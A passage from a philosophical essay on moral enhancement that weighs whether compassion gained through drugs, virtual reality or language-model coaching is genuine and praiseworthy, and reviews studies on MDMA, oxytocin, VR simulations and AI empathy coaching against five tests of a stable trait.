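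Alison probably still deserves more credit for becoming compassionate, since she spent years on it. Maslen and colleagues stress that people should look at effort over time. A champion's easy shot may rest on a decade of practice. They call this "effortful effortlessness", and it also describes Alison's easy kindness. But this difference between the two women is entirely in the past, and when they sit up with a friend tonight, they give up the same things for the same reason.

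Maslen and colleagues also describe a scientist, John, who is trying to develop a treatment for a deadly virus. He could use a new tool for his calculations or do them all by hand, which would take a huge effort that he isn't sure he can manage. They think that doing them by hand would be reckless, and that he would deserve less praise even if he succeeded. If Beth's pill works as the thought experiment says, Alison is a little like John, since she chose a slower and less certain method while other people put up with her temper. A real person would have good reasons to distrust such a pill, so it would not be reckless to be cautious about taking it.

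They also think that a person's overall credit depends on what she does with the effort she saves. Someone who develops three vaccines deserves more praise than someone who puts the same total effort into one. If Alison needed years to improve herself and Beth spent those years looking after lonely neighbours, Beth might deserve more praise overall.

Their account works less well as a guide to character. Suppose two brothers visit their mother in a nursing home every Sunday. One dreads the visits and forces himself to go, while the other enjoys her company. The visits are harder for the reluctant brother, so he seems to deserve more praise. Maslen and colleagues don't assume this, because the cheerful brother may stay longer or may have worked at enjoying the visits. They want to respect both Kant's admiration for people who do their duty when it is hard and Aristotle's admiration for people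 who learn to like doing it. But even if the reluctant brother deserves more credit, their mother would rather have the cheerful one there, and he has the better character by Aristotle's standard. So the credit a person deserves is a poor measure of how good her compassion is.

### People who are kind by nature

If Beth deserves little praise because compassion came to her without effort, it seems that a naturally kind person should deserve little too. Maslen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which three people keep a healthy weight. Karl has a fast metabolism and never thinks about his weight. Berit loves exercise, while Jacek hates it and goes to the gym anyway. Maslen and colleagues think Karl deserves the least praise, because his weight is not his doing, but they refuse to rank Berit below Jacek without knowing more about how much time she spends exercising and how she came to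 enjoy it.

Like Karl, a woman who has been gentle since infancy never decided to become compassionate, whereas Beth did decide to become kinder. If credit depends on commitment that requires sacrifice, Beth may deserve more credit for having her compassion than the gentle woman does. Hardly anyone calls the gentle woman's compassion fake, so a lack of credit is no reason to call Beth's compassion fake.

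People do praise the naturally kind, often more warmly than those who have to try, but the praise may not be for an achievement. Maslen and colleagues distinguish praising a person for producing something from appreciating the thing produced. We can marvel at a cheetah's sprint without thinking that the cheetah deserves credit for it. Admiring a kind woman is more personal than admiring a sprint, because her compassion is a matter of what she cares about. When we call her kind, we think well of her, whether or not she had to work at it. If such admiration is appropriate for someone born kind, it is appropriate for Beth too.

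Alison's effort was not wholly her own doing either, since a persistent temperament is partly luck. John Rawls argued that even the capacity to make an effort is unfairly distributed. Maslen and colleagues reply that people control their effort more than their talents, and they quote Nozick's remark that it needn't be that "the foundations underlying desert are themselves deserved, all the way ...". That seems sensible, because otherwise nobody would deserve credit for anything. But by the same reasoning, Beth may deserve credit for helping even if she doesn't deserve credit for the compassion that makes her want to help.

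### Is credit a reason to refuse the pill?

Even if the cheapened achievement argument succeeds, Gordon and colleagues think it gives people a reason to refuse an enhancer only when everything else is equal, which it seldom is when other people are suffering because of someone's faults. They suggest that choosing the slow route to earn more praise might even be "a kind of moral narcissism". A woman who kept shouting at her children for several more years so that she could take full credit for stopping would be badly confused about why she ought to stop.

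Alison need not be a narcissist to choose the slow route. She might want to understand what she has been doing wrong, or she might distrust drugs. But while a runner can reasonably train for a medal, credit is a strange aim in morality, because someone who acts compassionately to win praise is not practising compassion.

A more serious worry about credit, which Gordon and colleagues attribute to Alfred Archer, is that moral enhancement could raise the standard for praise and leave the unenhanced behind. Experiments suggest how this might happen. *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required* (Anderson, Nichols and Pizarro, 2024) reports that participants thought actions beyond the call of duty deserved more praise than dutiful ones, and also thought them less likely to happen. If most people took a compassion pill, visiting a bereaved neighbour might become expected. A shy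 man who had to steel himself to visit would then get less praise than he does now, although the visit would be just as hard for him. That would be unfair to him, but it would not make his neighbours' compassion any less real.

### What people think of pills and praise

Lucas, Douglas and Faber (2024), in *How moral bioenhancement affects perceived praiseworthiness*, found that people praise an action less when the person who did it became more moral through a biological or technical intervention rather than a traditional method such as self-education. Gordon and colleagues report that dislike of the technology itself did not seem to explain the difference. Participants mainly thought that enhanced people had made less effort.

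This supports the claim that many people accept something like the second premise of the cheapened achievement argument. It also challenges the idea that Beth and Alison deserve equal praise for the same night with a friend, because the participants were judging actions and apparently gave them less credit because of how the person had become moral. But effort usually goes together with commitment, and Maslen and colleagues think effort is often a good sign of commitment. People might be using effort to judge how much a person cares about becoming better. Researchers could test this by describing someone who sells her car to pay for the treatment and accepts a serious risk of side effects. If participants still gave her little praise, they would seem to care about effort itself.

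The examples also matter. They included a surgically implanted "moral pacemaker" and a subliminal television like the one Douglas had imagined. Gordon and colleagues object that these are unrealistic and leave the person with almost nothing to do. They say they are studying facilitative methods, which people may well judge differently.

The survey about the 13-year-old bully measured support for treating him, not praise. The 42-point gap that Specker and colleagues found between the video game and the pill was 1.38 times the typical spread of the ratings (Cohen's *d* = 1.38). Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded 91 of the 384 who finished because they failed a question about what they had read. The remaining 293 were not a representative sample of Americans, but a gap this large is unlikely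 to be due to chance.

The gap was 45 points when the school would require the bully to take part, and 27 points when the programme was compulsory for children whom a test had identified as likely to become bullies. When Specker and colleagues asked participants whether they would join such a programme themselves, the game was ahead by 39 points.

Participants were also about 13 points more willing to make the bully take the pill when he was someone else's child than when they imagined him as their own. The pill would presumably produce equally genuine empathy in either child, so the difference must have another explanation, most likely that parents worry more about risks to their own children. Participants who imagined giving the pill to their own child did mention safety more often, although the description had said the pill was safe.

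Specker and colleagues also asked people to explain their ratings. In 68 of the 202 comments giving reasons against a programme, people said that drugs should not be used, for instance because they are artificial or because nothing was medically wrong with the child. In another 36, people called the programme superficial. This was the closest the survey came to the question of whether the empathy would be real. But they may have meant that the effect would wear off, an objection that does not apply to Beth, whose compassion lasts.

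Other comments suggest that people wanted the child to learn something. When participants described a good response to bullying, they mentioned teaching 48 times and punishment 8 times. Specker and colleagues infer that the public cares about whether a child comes to understand why bullying is wrong, and not only about whether he stops. If so, some participants may have supported the game because they assumed that children learn from games and not from pills. They might then also support a drug that helped the child to learn.

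Specker and colleagues conclude that "means matter morally", but they showed only that means matter to people. A large majority can be wrong about a moral question, and their reasons may depend on factual errors. Surveys can still help philosophers see whether a premise they find obvious is obvious to others, and what people are reacting to. They also matter in practice, because a voluntary programme of moral enhancement would achieve little if the public refused to join.

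Answers about support or praise are especially weak evidence about whether empathy is genuine. A participant could oppose giving her son the pill and think he would deserve little credit if he took it, yet still believe he would come to care about the boy he used to bully. To find out whether participants consider such empathy genuine, researchers would have to tell them that the change had lasted for years and continued after the treatment ended. They could then ask whether the child really cares about his former victim and, separately, how much praise he deserves.

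## Whether engineered methods produce the same trait

Origin-independence supports counting Beth's empathy as genuine only if she really ends up like Alison, as the thought experiment stipulates. Experiments that tried to increase empathy with drugs, virtual reality and software give some idea of how close real methods come to producing the same trait.

Most of the experiments measure empathy within a few hours of the treatment, often by asking people how they feel. Someone could do well on such a measure and still be nothing like Alison. To have her trait, a person would have to pass five harder tests:

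1. Does the change last? A virtue is a stable trait, so a drug that makes a man tender for one evening has only changed his mood.
2. Does it carry over to new people and settings? Someone moved by a film about one refugee should also notice that the old man downstairs has stopped going out.
3. Does it survive when helping is costly? Beth's friend may need her on the night before a job interview.
4. Does it respond to reasons? A compassionate friend goes home when the mourner wants to be alone.
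5. Does it extend beyond the person's own group? Most people find it easier to feel for a neighbour than for someone who votes for a party they detest.

All five tests concern what a person is like now, so people can use them whether or not they think a trait's origin matters. The tests are also hard to pass. Many people with kind parents and decades of practice would fail one or two, and it would be unfair to hold someone who trained with a headset to a higher standard.

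### Fifteen minutes of homelessness

*Building long-term empathy* (Herrera et al., 2018) followed people for eight weeks after they took another person's perspective, compared with two weeks at most in earlier experiments. In the first experiment, 117 people from a university and the San Francisco Bay Area spent about 15 minutes on a story in which they become homeless. They lose their job, cannot pay the rent even after selling most of their belongings, and live in their car until the police impound it. They then ride a bus at night for warmth, where one man may try to get too close and another may try to steal their backpack.

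About half the participants read the story and imagined that it was happening to them. The others went through it in a virtual reality headset. The readers imagined how hard it would be to find a toothbrush in the car, while the headset users had to look around the car until they found it.

Immediately afterwards, participants rated how compassionate, sympathetic, touched and softhearted they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The headset users averaged 5.29 and the readers 4.80, and the headset users also felt more personal distress. At the follow-ups after two, four and eight weeks, Herrera and colleagues found no significant difference in felt empathy between the groups. The final averages were 4.99 and 4.43, so the gap was about as large as before, but with groups this small it could be due to chance. Attitudes towards homeless people became less favourable in both groups over the eight weeks,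 but more slowly among the headset users.

The researchers also left each participant alone with a petition for more affordable housing, after a reminder that the measure would raise their taxes. Of the headset users, 49 out of 60 (82%) signed, compared with 35 out of 57 readers (61%). But when participants could give up to $10 of their pay to a homeless shelter, the two groups gave similar amounts, about $6.00 and $5.40. So the headset made a difference when helping cost nothing that day, but no clear difference when participants believed they were giving away real money.

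A second experiment, with 439 people, makes even the signatures hard to interpret. It added one group that played through the story on an ordinary screen and another that only read facts and statistics about homelessness.

| Group | Felt empathy (1 to 7) | Signed the petition |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | 5.16 | 98 of 115 (85%) |
| Ordinary screen | 5.21 | 75 of 113 (66%) |
| Written story | 5.31 | 66 of 104 (63%) |
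| Facts only | 4.79 | 80 of 107 (75%) |

This time the headset users felt no more empathy than the people who read the story. The people who read statistics felt the least, yet they signed the petition at a higher rate than the story readers, and their rate did not differ significantly from that of the headset users. Across the whole experiment, people who reported more empathy were hardly any more likely to support the housing measure or to give more money (the correlations were 0.03 and 0.04). The donations are not very informative, because 70% of participants gave the full $10. The petition was supposed to show empathy in action, but Herrera and colleagues acknowledge that signers may have acted from empathy, greater awareness of the problem or a wish to look good.

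The statistics may even have done better than the headset on the fourth test, because a person who signs after reading why people lose their homes has at least read some reasons for signing. The headset users had a vivid fifteen-minute experience, and nobody asked whether they would have changed their minds if they had learned that the housing measure would not work.

Empathy for one person may be harder to carry over to others than these results suggest. A nurse who learned to understand one widow but was no better with the next would not have learned much. In *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018) had 180 people use a virtual environment, then play games for money with a partner they believed was a fellow student. Some had experienced a day in that partner's life, some a day in another person's life,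 and some had done something neutral. The simulation made people more inclined to take their partner's perspective only if it had shown them that partner's life.

The homelessness simulation did somewhat better in this respect. Participants played an invented character, but they kept more favourable attitudes towards real homeless people they had never met. This may be because an attitude towards a whole group is easier to change than the habit of wondering what a particular stranger is thinking.

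### Virtual reality and other software across many trials

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, usually by expressing each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. A 2021 meta-analysis by Martingano and colleagues concluded that virtual reality improves affective empathy but not cognitive empathy. *The effectiveness of digital interventions for enhancing empathy in adults* (Williams, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement in empathy of 0.44, with virtual reality no more effective than traditional methods.

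*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026), a review, similarly puts the short-term effect of virtual reality at 0.51 for affective empathy and 0.21 for cognitive empathy. The cognitive estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The review also cites evidence that affective empathy rises just after a session and then returns to its earlier level. If so, virtual reality often fails the first test. It may also leave people feeling more for others without understanding them any better, as Ramirez and colleagues feared.

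Williams and colleagues' own meta-analysis is more recent and less encouraging. It covers 24 randomised trials with 3,137 adults, who used virtual reality, phone apps, online courses, video games or recordings. The average effect was 0.19. Small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished, and when Williams and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Virtual reality did no better than the other formats, although only seven comparisons involved it.

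Most of the trials stopped measuring when the training ended. Six followed up one to twelve weeks later, and their average effect was 0.29, slightly better than the result for all the trials. This suggests that some of the improvement can last. But researchers who follow people up may also have designed better training, and six trials are too few to show whether others went unpublished.

An average of this kind can also hide differences in what the trials measured. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy to compassion* (2024) cites a review that found 43 distinct definitions of empathy in the research literature. In some trials in the meta-analysis, participants reported how well they had imagined someone's feelings, while in others researchers observed what participants did. Most trials relied on self-reports, and people who have just finished an empathy course know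 which answers the researchers hope for.

Few of these measures bear directly on moral motivation. In 2020, Rueda and Lara found little evidence that campaigners' virtual reality films affected people's altruistic motives, though they were more hopeful about simulations that give users another body. They also argued that projects of either kind should aim at empathy guided by reasons. The 2024 study begins to take this up by extending virtual reality research to compassion and moral reasoning. Even a high score for felt empathy does not measure whether a person's feelings respond to reasons.

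### MDMA

MDMA (ecstasy) seems a more promising candidate for Beth's pill, because people who take it often report feeling close to others. Hysek, Schmid and colleagues (2014), in *MDMA enhances emotional empathy and prosocial behavior*, gave 32 healthy volunteers the drug and a placebo in separate sessions at least ten days apart. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which session involved the drug. The volunteers looked at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, identified what each person was feeling, and rated how much they felt for that person. They also divided money between themselves and someone else, knowing that two volunteers, chosen at random, would receive what they had earned.

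The drug increased how much the men felt for the people in the photographs, and the men also became more generous. In both respects they reached about the level of the women on placebo. The women did not change significantly in either. Cognitive empathy, as measured by the photographs, did not improve in men or women. In a separate test of facial expressions, women became worse at recognising fear, anger and sadness. (All the volunteers took the same dose, so the women, who weighed less, had more of the drug in their blood.)

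People on MDMA felt more for those in photographs of happy scenes, but the increase for unhappy scenes was not significant. This is the most important detail for Beth because compassion is a response to suffering. If a drug makes someone warmer only towards people who are happy, it hasn't made him more compassionate. And if it also makes fear and sadness harder to see, someone who takes it before visiting a grieving friend may be affectionate but not notice that the friend is desperate for the visit to end.

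Later research mostly supports these findings. Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy*, pooled four studies with 102 people who took the photograph test. MDMA increased how much people said they felt for others by 0.29 standard deviations and had no significant effect on cognitive empathy. In a larger set of 294 people, it reduced recognition of fear by 0.24 standard deviations and of anger by 0.23. The anger results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that some had not been published.

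A London trial found no benefit even while the drug was working. Borissova, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy*, gave MDMA and a placebo to 25 people who had used the drug before. On MDMA they felt euphoric and closer to others, but they were no more trusting when judging strangers' faces and no more generous when dividing £5 with another participant. Their responses to happy, angry and sad stories did not change either. That last result is weaker evidence, because the researchers asked how good or bad each story made people feel rather than how much they felt for someone in it.

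Borissova and colleagues also asked about empathy three days later, and participants' ratings were no different from before they took the drug. All the studies that Peled-Avron and colleagues pooled likewise gave people a single dose and measured its immediate effects, so none of them can show that MDMA changes anyone's character.

A drug with brief effects could still help someone make a lasting change. Researchers have tested MDMA alongside psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, partly because they hope patients will trust the therapist more and talk more openly. MDMA would then be a facilitative means, since much of the lasting change would come from the conversations. Someone could use it similarly to become more compassionate, perhaps by listening to what her family has been telling her. But to show that this works, researchers would need to measure how she treats her family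 months after she took the drug.

### Oxytocin

The pill in Specker and colleagues' survey about the young bully was based on oxytocin, which journalists often call the love hormone. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022), a review, cites an influential study by Kosfeld and colleagues that linked the hormone to trust. By 2015, six studies had failed to reproduce the result. One of the original researchers then helped run a large replication, published in 2020, which concluded that the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed".

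The same review looks at a well-known claim that oxytocin improves "mind-reading". Thirty people had to choose the right word for the expression in each of 36 photographs. They got about 27 right after a nasal spray of oxytocin and about 26 right after a spray without it. Even if that difference is real, it is too small to notice in a friend.

Other research has examined who benefits from oxytocin's effects. *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (De Dreu and colleagues, 2010) reports three experiments in which men took oxytocin or a placebo and made decisions that affected their own earnings, those of their group and those of a competing group. Oxytocin produced a pattern the researchers called "tend and defend": the men became more trusting and cooperative towards their own group, and more aggressive towards the competing group in defence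 but not in unprovoked attack.

If that were the whole effect, oxytocin would fail the fifth test, because a man who took it might be devoted to his family but quicker to act against the family next door. Later research has made this effect less certain. According to *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* (2022), the hormone makes people like their own group more without changing their feelings about other groups. Dutch participants, for example, liked other Dutch people more after taking it.

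*Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes the findings on oxytocin and conflict between groups as inconsistent. In some studies oxytocin made people more aggressive towards outsiders, and in others it made them kinder or less aggressive. In the paper's own experiment, 204 people played a game in which they could give up money to help their team beat a rival pair. Among men, changes in testosterone during the game were linked to changes in willingness to make this sacrifice, but oxytocin greatly weakened the link. In women, oxytocin's effects did not depend on testosterone. Because its effects differ so much from person to person, oxytocin is far from being a drug that reliably makes people compassionate.

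*No evidence that MDMA induced enhancement of emotional empathy is related to peripheral oxytocin levels* (Kuypers et al., 2014) directly tested how MDMA and oxytocin affect empathy. MDMA increased affective empathy, while oxytocin had no effect on empathy or social interaction.

### Coaching by a language model

Unlike drugs, which act on what people feel, software can work on what they say. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) asked 968 American adults to comfort a language model playing someone in trouble. The character had lost a job, missed a promotion, felt undervalued at work, or had a parent who was seriously ill or had just died. Each participant had three typed conversations of about four minutes, each on a different trouble.

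The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first received no help between conversations. The second watched two videos, less than two minutes long in total, in which a human expert explained how to make people feel heard. The third received personal feedback from an AI coach and could ask it questions. The fourth had both the coach and the videos. The session took about 20 minutes.

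A language model then scored every conversation. Participants gained points for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing that they understood. They lost points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to themselves and dismissing the other person's feelings. Compared with the group that had no help, the videos raised the overall score by 0.55 standard deviations, the coach by 0.98, and both together by 1.26.

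These are large effects for such a short session. The coach improved all six behaviours. It did most to get people to ask more questions that drew the other person out (0.59) and give less unwanted advice (0.57), and least to stop them talking about themselves (0.22). But the improvement was less widespread than the averages suggest. Only 22% of the people with the coach and 26% of those with both kinds of help improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without help.

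Coached participants used one of the coach's suggested phrases in full in only 1.3% of conversations, though in about a quarter they borrowed at least three words in a row, such as "it sounds like". Their replies remained much more varied than those of language models doing the same task.

The participants may have been learning what GPT-4o scores highly, because this older OpenAI model played the person in trouble, coached the participants and scored them, using the same list of good and bad behaviours. To check this, Kumar and colleagues showed 150 people pairs of conversations and asked which would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by 10 points, people preferred the higher-scoring conversation 93% of the time, so the scores reflect something people value. But the coach raised scores by an average of only 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would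 prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their statistical model implies a figure closer to 58%.

The experiment measured how well people expressed empathy, not how much concern they had. Kumar and colleagues say that the coaching does not try to teach people to feel what others feel. In the experiment, people who described themselves as empathic did no better in the conversations than people who did not. After their conversations, 87% of participants thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the scoring model rated them that highly in only 9% of cases. Kumar and colleagues call this the "silent empathy effect", in which people feel for someone but don't know how to show it.

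This is encouraging for anyone whose pill gave her concern without skill, since 20 minutes with a coach might help her give her friends better advice. But the same 20 minutes would have helped Marek just as much in his first week, when he cared only about his bonus. Kumar and colleagues argue that the training doesn't threaten authenticity, since doctors and therapists also take lessons in expressing empathy and nobody thinks this makes their caring false. They are right about doctors who care, but a high score doesn't show whether a doctor is one of them.

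As for the five tests, participants did apply what they had learned to conversations about new troubles. But these conversations followed within minutes, in typed exchanges with the same kind of simulated partner, and helping took no effort beyond typing. Kumar and colleagues also limited the experiment to the kind of support people give strangers and coworkers. A wife may prefer the way her husband responded before he learned to say "it sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed."

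An earlier trial gives some evidence that practice with software can affect how people treat a human being. *Could Empathy Be Taught?* (2025), a systematic review, includes a 2016 experiment by Foster and colleagues in which 70 medical students practised with simulated patients on a computer and then met an actor playing a patient. Students who received feedback on their empathy scored 2.91, compared with 2.20 for students who instead learned more about the simulated patient's background. But the feedback group did not do significantly better than a third group, which practised without either. The test also used an actor rather than a real patient, and the students knew that somebody was assessing them.

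### How ordinary methods compare

Nobody has shown that any of these methods produces a lasting, general and well-judged concern for other people. Ordinary methods aren't known to produce it either, so the lack of evidence counts much less against the engineered ones than it otherwise would.

Ordinary empathy training includes role play, lectures, demonstrations and practice with feedback. In a meta-analysis by Teding van Berkhout and Malouff, cited by Williams and colleagues, this training had an average effect of 0.63, more than three times that of the digital methods. Williams and colleagues suggest that people may need to learn empathy from other people, or that the software was too crude. Only one trial in their analysis gave people feedback on what they had practised, and their search for studies ended in February 2024, before Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

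Part of the gap may come from how researchers measured empathy. Teding van Berkhout and Malouff found larger effects with objective measures than with self-reports, and most of the digital trials used only self-reports. A more informative study, described in *Could Empathy Be Taught?*, compared two methods directly. Its 42 nursing students rated the empathy they had shown higher in role play than in practice with simulated patients. But Kumar and colleagues found that people are poor judges of how much empathy they show.

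Ordinary training can also aim at something other than concern for other people. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* reports that compassion-focused therapy makes patients more compassionate towards themselves and less self-critical. These changes may be valuable, but a patient can make them without treating other people any better, as when a mother learns to forgive herself for shouting at her children but keeps shouting at them.

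Herrera and colleagues' experiments also allow a comparison with reading fiction, because some participants read a story about an invented character whose experiences were based on real people's lives. These readers felt as much empathy as the headset users in the second experiment and somewhat less in the first. Their felt empathy fell from 4.80 to 4.43 over eight weeks, and their attitudes towards homeless people became less favourable. The short story therefore did no better than the headset on the first test. A long novel might do more, because a reader can spend weeks with Anna Karenina and keep thinking about her for years. By the same reasoning, spending more than 15 minutes in a headset might also do more.

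Imagining another person's point of view, which parents and teachers have long encouraged, can backfire. *Disrupting the "empathy machine"* (2022) reports research in which people who took the perspective of competitors or members of other groups became less empathetic towards them. Someone who imagines a rival's thoughts may conclude that the rival plans to cheat.

Ordinary upbringing does not do well on the fifth test either. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* (2025) reports an experiment in which people could benefit either a member of their own group or an outsider. The odds of their choosing the generous option were more than four times as high for a member of their own group. This favouritism appeared in every country and was somewhat stronger among generous people than among selfish ones, perhaps because selfish people give little to anybody. If favouring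 one's own group were enough to make empathy fake, there would be very little genuine empathy in any of the 20 countries.

This comparison removes one unfair objection to engineered empathy, but it does not show that a headset is as good as Alison's years of practice. The trials compare short interventions with each other. Alison spent years learning how her temper affected people, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to a decade of trying to be kinder. The best evidence for her method is the everyday observation that most compassionate people became so gradually, among other people. They may also have started out kinder than average, which is why researchers prefer randomised trials when possible.

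The table shows how the methods did on the five tests. "Not measured" refers only to the trials described above; other studies may have measured the same thing.

| Method | Lasts | Carries over | Survives cost | Responds to reasons | Extends beyond own group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality | Attitudes declined more slowly over eight weeks; affective empathy tends to fade | To homeless people in general, but not from one student to another | More signatures, but no larger donations | Not measured | More favourable attitudes towards homeless people than after a written story |
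| MDMA | No change in self-rated empathy three days later | Not measured outside the laboratory | Men more generous in one trial, no change in another | Not measured | Not measured |
| Oxytocin | Not measured | Not measured outside the laboratory | Some costly cooperation, mainly within the group | Not measured | Inconsistent, with several studies finding favouritism |
| Coaching by a language model | Measured only within one session | To new troubles, with simulated partners | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
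| Ordinary empathy training | Not shown by the pooled result | Not shown by the pooled result | Not shown by the pooled result | Not shown by the pooled result | Not shown by the pooled result |
| Reading a first-person story | Felt empathy and attitudes declined over eight weeks | Not measured separately | Fewer signatures than after virtual reality, similar donations | Not measured | Attitudes towards homeless people became less favourable over time |
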